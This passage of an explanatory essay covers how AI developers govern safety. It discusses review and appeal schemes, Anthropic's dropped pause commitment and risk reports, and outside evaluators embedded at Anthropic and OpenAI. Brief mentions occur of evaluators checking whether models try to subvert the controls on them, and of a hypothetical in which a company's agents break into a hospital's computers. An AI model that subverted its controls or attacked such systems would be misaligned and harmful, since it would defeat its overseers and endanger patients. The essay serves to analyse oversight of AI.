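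Matching the strictness of review to the risk saves more good ideas, as long as the sorting is accurate. In the earlier example of 90 good ideas and 10 bad ones, about 58 good ideas and 1 bad one survive if every idea needs two approvals. If a quick screen sends 9 of the bad ideas and 9 of the good ones to that strict review and approves the rest, about 87 good ideas and 2 bad ones survive. The screen is better than strict review for every idea unless a bad idea does more than about 32 times as much harm as a good idea does good. If the screen catches only 7 of the bad ideas, that threshold falls to about 11 times, so it matters who fills in the questionnaire, as with Meta's automated reviews.

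Giving reasons and allowing appeals can save good ideas that a reviewer misunderstood. If everyone whose idea is refused appeals to a second, independent reviewer, an idea needs approval from only one of the two. Compared with a single reviewer, that saves about 14 of the 90 good ideas and lets through 2 more of the 10 bad ones. If reviewers give specific reasons, and half of the people with bad ideas give up because they have no answer, only 1 more bad idea gets through. Appeals are then worthwhile if a bad idea does less than about 14 times as much harm as a good idea does good, which would be true of most product features but not of the most dangerous models.

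Exempting safety research makes sense because delaying it also delays better safeguards. Anthropic exempts it from its 14-day wait. But deciding what counts as safety research is difficult. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI with both debugging and alignment during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Debugging might make a model safer, more capable or both, and a researcher in a hurry will call it safety research. If people stretched the definition, an exemption from queues and paperwork would still do little harm, but an exemption from containment could be disastrous.

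If a safety adviser has no power to veto, an engineer can discuss a half-formed idea with her without fear that she will block it. She should then hear about problems while they are easy to fix. But managers can ignore her, as OpenAI's did when testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update. A company can reduce that risk by requiring managers to answer her advice in writing, or by letting her publish it.

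### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a rigid commitment to pause if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that the company lacked. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes goals for its safety work and regular reports on risk instead.

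Anthropic gave several reasons: it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead.

The first reason is a good argument against automatic rules. If a test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, a rule based on it will sometimes stop a safe model. Kaplan's argument is weaker because it depends on where the danger comes from. If the danger is that someone builds an uncontrollable system, a pause by one company may only change who builds it. But if the danger is that Anthropic's own agents break into a hospital's computers, Anthropic can prevent that by pausing, whatever its rivals do.

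Critics said Anthropic had given up the restraint just as it was becoming necessary. Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. The exception for close competition is also very broad, because Anthropic's American rivals are so close behind or ahead that it would seldom have a lead it considered significant.

Much of the restraint now depends on the quality of the risk reports, and the early ones had problems. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,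 research group says*. It is encouraging that outsiders caught both problems, but neither finding obliged Anthropic to stop anything.

Anthropic's behaviour since then gives some support to each side. It delayed its next model in November though no incident had prompted it, so a company can show restraint without a rigid promise. But it chose the length of the delay itself and can choose differently next time. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei now wants the law to set safety thresholds for all frontier developers and let the government block unsafe models. This fits the company's explanation that it objected to being bound alone. Mowshowitz doubts that such rules would constrain companies in practice, and notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and a separate policy for its own use.

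The rewrite probably made little difference to ordinary good ideas. The old promise could have stopped Anthropic from training a model, but it did not determine whether four engineers could build a bill-switching agent. Anthropic therefore weakened a protection against the most harmful things it could do, without doing much about the good ideas that its staff miss or abandon every day.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

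In September 2026 Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The main argument for embedding evaluators is about timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedding evaluators might also lose fewer good ideas than reviewing just before launch. Embedded evaluators can raise a problem while it is easy to fix, and a team doesn't have to explain its whole project to somebody who has followed it for months. No one seems to have tested whether embedding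 loses fewer ideas.

Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the material and share evidence and conclusions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It started in October with six people from METR, who have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

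OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ for each. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to check whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
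| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Public reports, including on the limits of the access |

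Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this falls short of Altman's pledge, since OpenAI often approves both the individual evaluators and the staff they meet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept the pledge, though he welcomes the programme and thinks the partners are credible. Goodfire's role looks least like oversight, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic's version is closer to what Amodei promised, but an employee who worked on the model's architecture would see things METR can't.

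Publication rights can also be limited in practice. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, though METR could at least tell them how much was missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said that this project was separate from the embedded programme.

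The September promises surprised staff at both companies, El Cronista reported, and some feared that outsiders would endanger the security of their most valuable technology. One person called the plan a source of "conflict". OpenAI had recently been restricting even its own employees' access, partly to stop a dishonest employee from tampering with its systems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic tries to limit leaks by isolating the six evaluators, so that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what they are doing.

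If an evaluator leaked a harmless training trick to a rival, Anthropic would lose an advantage, but society would get the trick sooner. Society would lose out later if researchers stopped looking for tricks that their company could no longer keep to itself. A leak of a dangerous method would be worse, and the harm would be immediate. Secrecy rules for evaluators can therefore protect both innovation and safety, but a company can also use them to hide an embarrassing risk.

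Scrutiny might do more damage than leaks. A researcher who knows that an outsider may read her notes could stop writing down half-formed ideas, much as the phone factory's workers hid their improvements from managers. There is no evidence that this has happened, since the staff concerns reported so far are mostly about security. Evaluators could make it less likely by asking only about danger, not about the quality of ideas.

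They also have limited time. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Six people can't follow every project at a company with thousands of staff. They will probably concentrate on the most dangerous models and may never review the bill-switching agent.

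Private conversations would let evaluators learn more in the time they have. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An engineer could then describe a danger her manager had played down, or a harmless project she had dropped because she thought it had little hope of passing review. The company would be unlikely to select her for an interview if it chose whom evaluators met.
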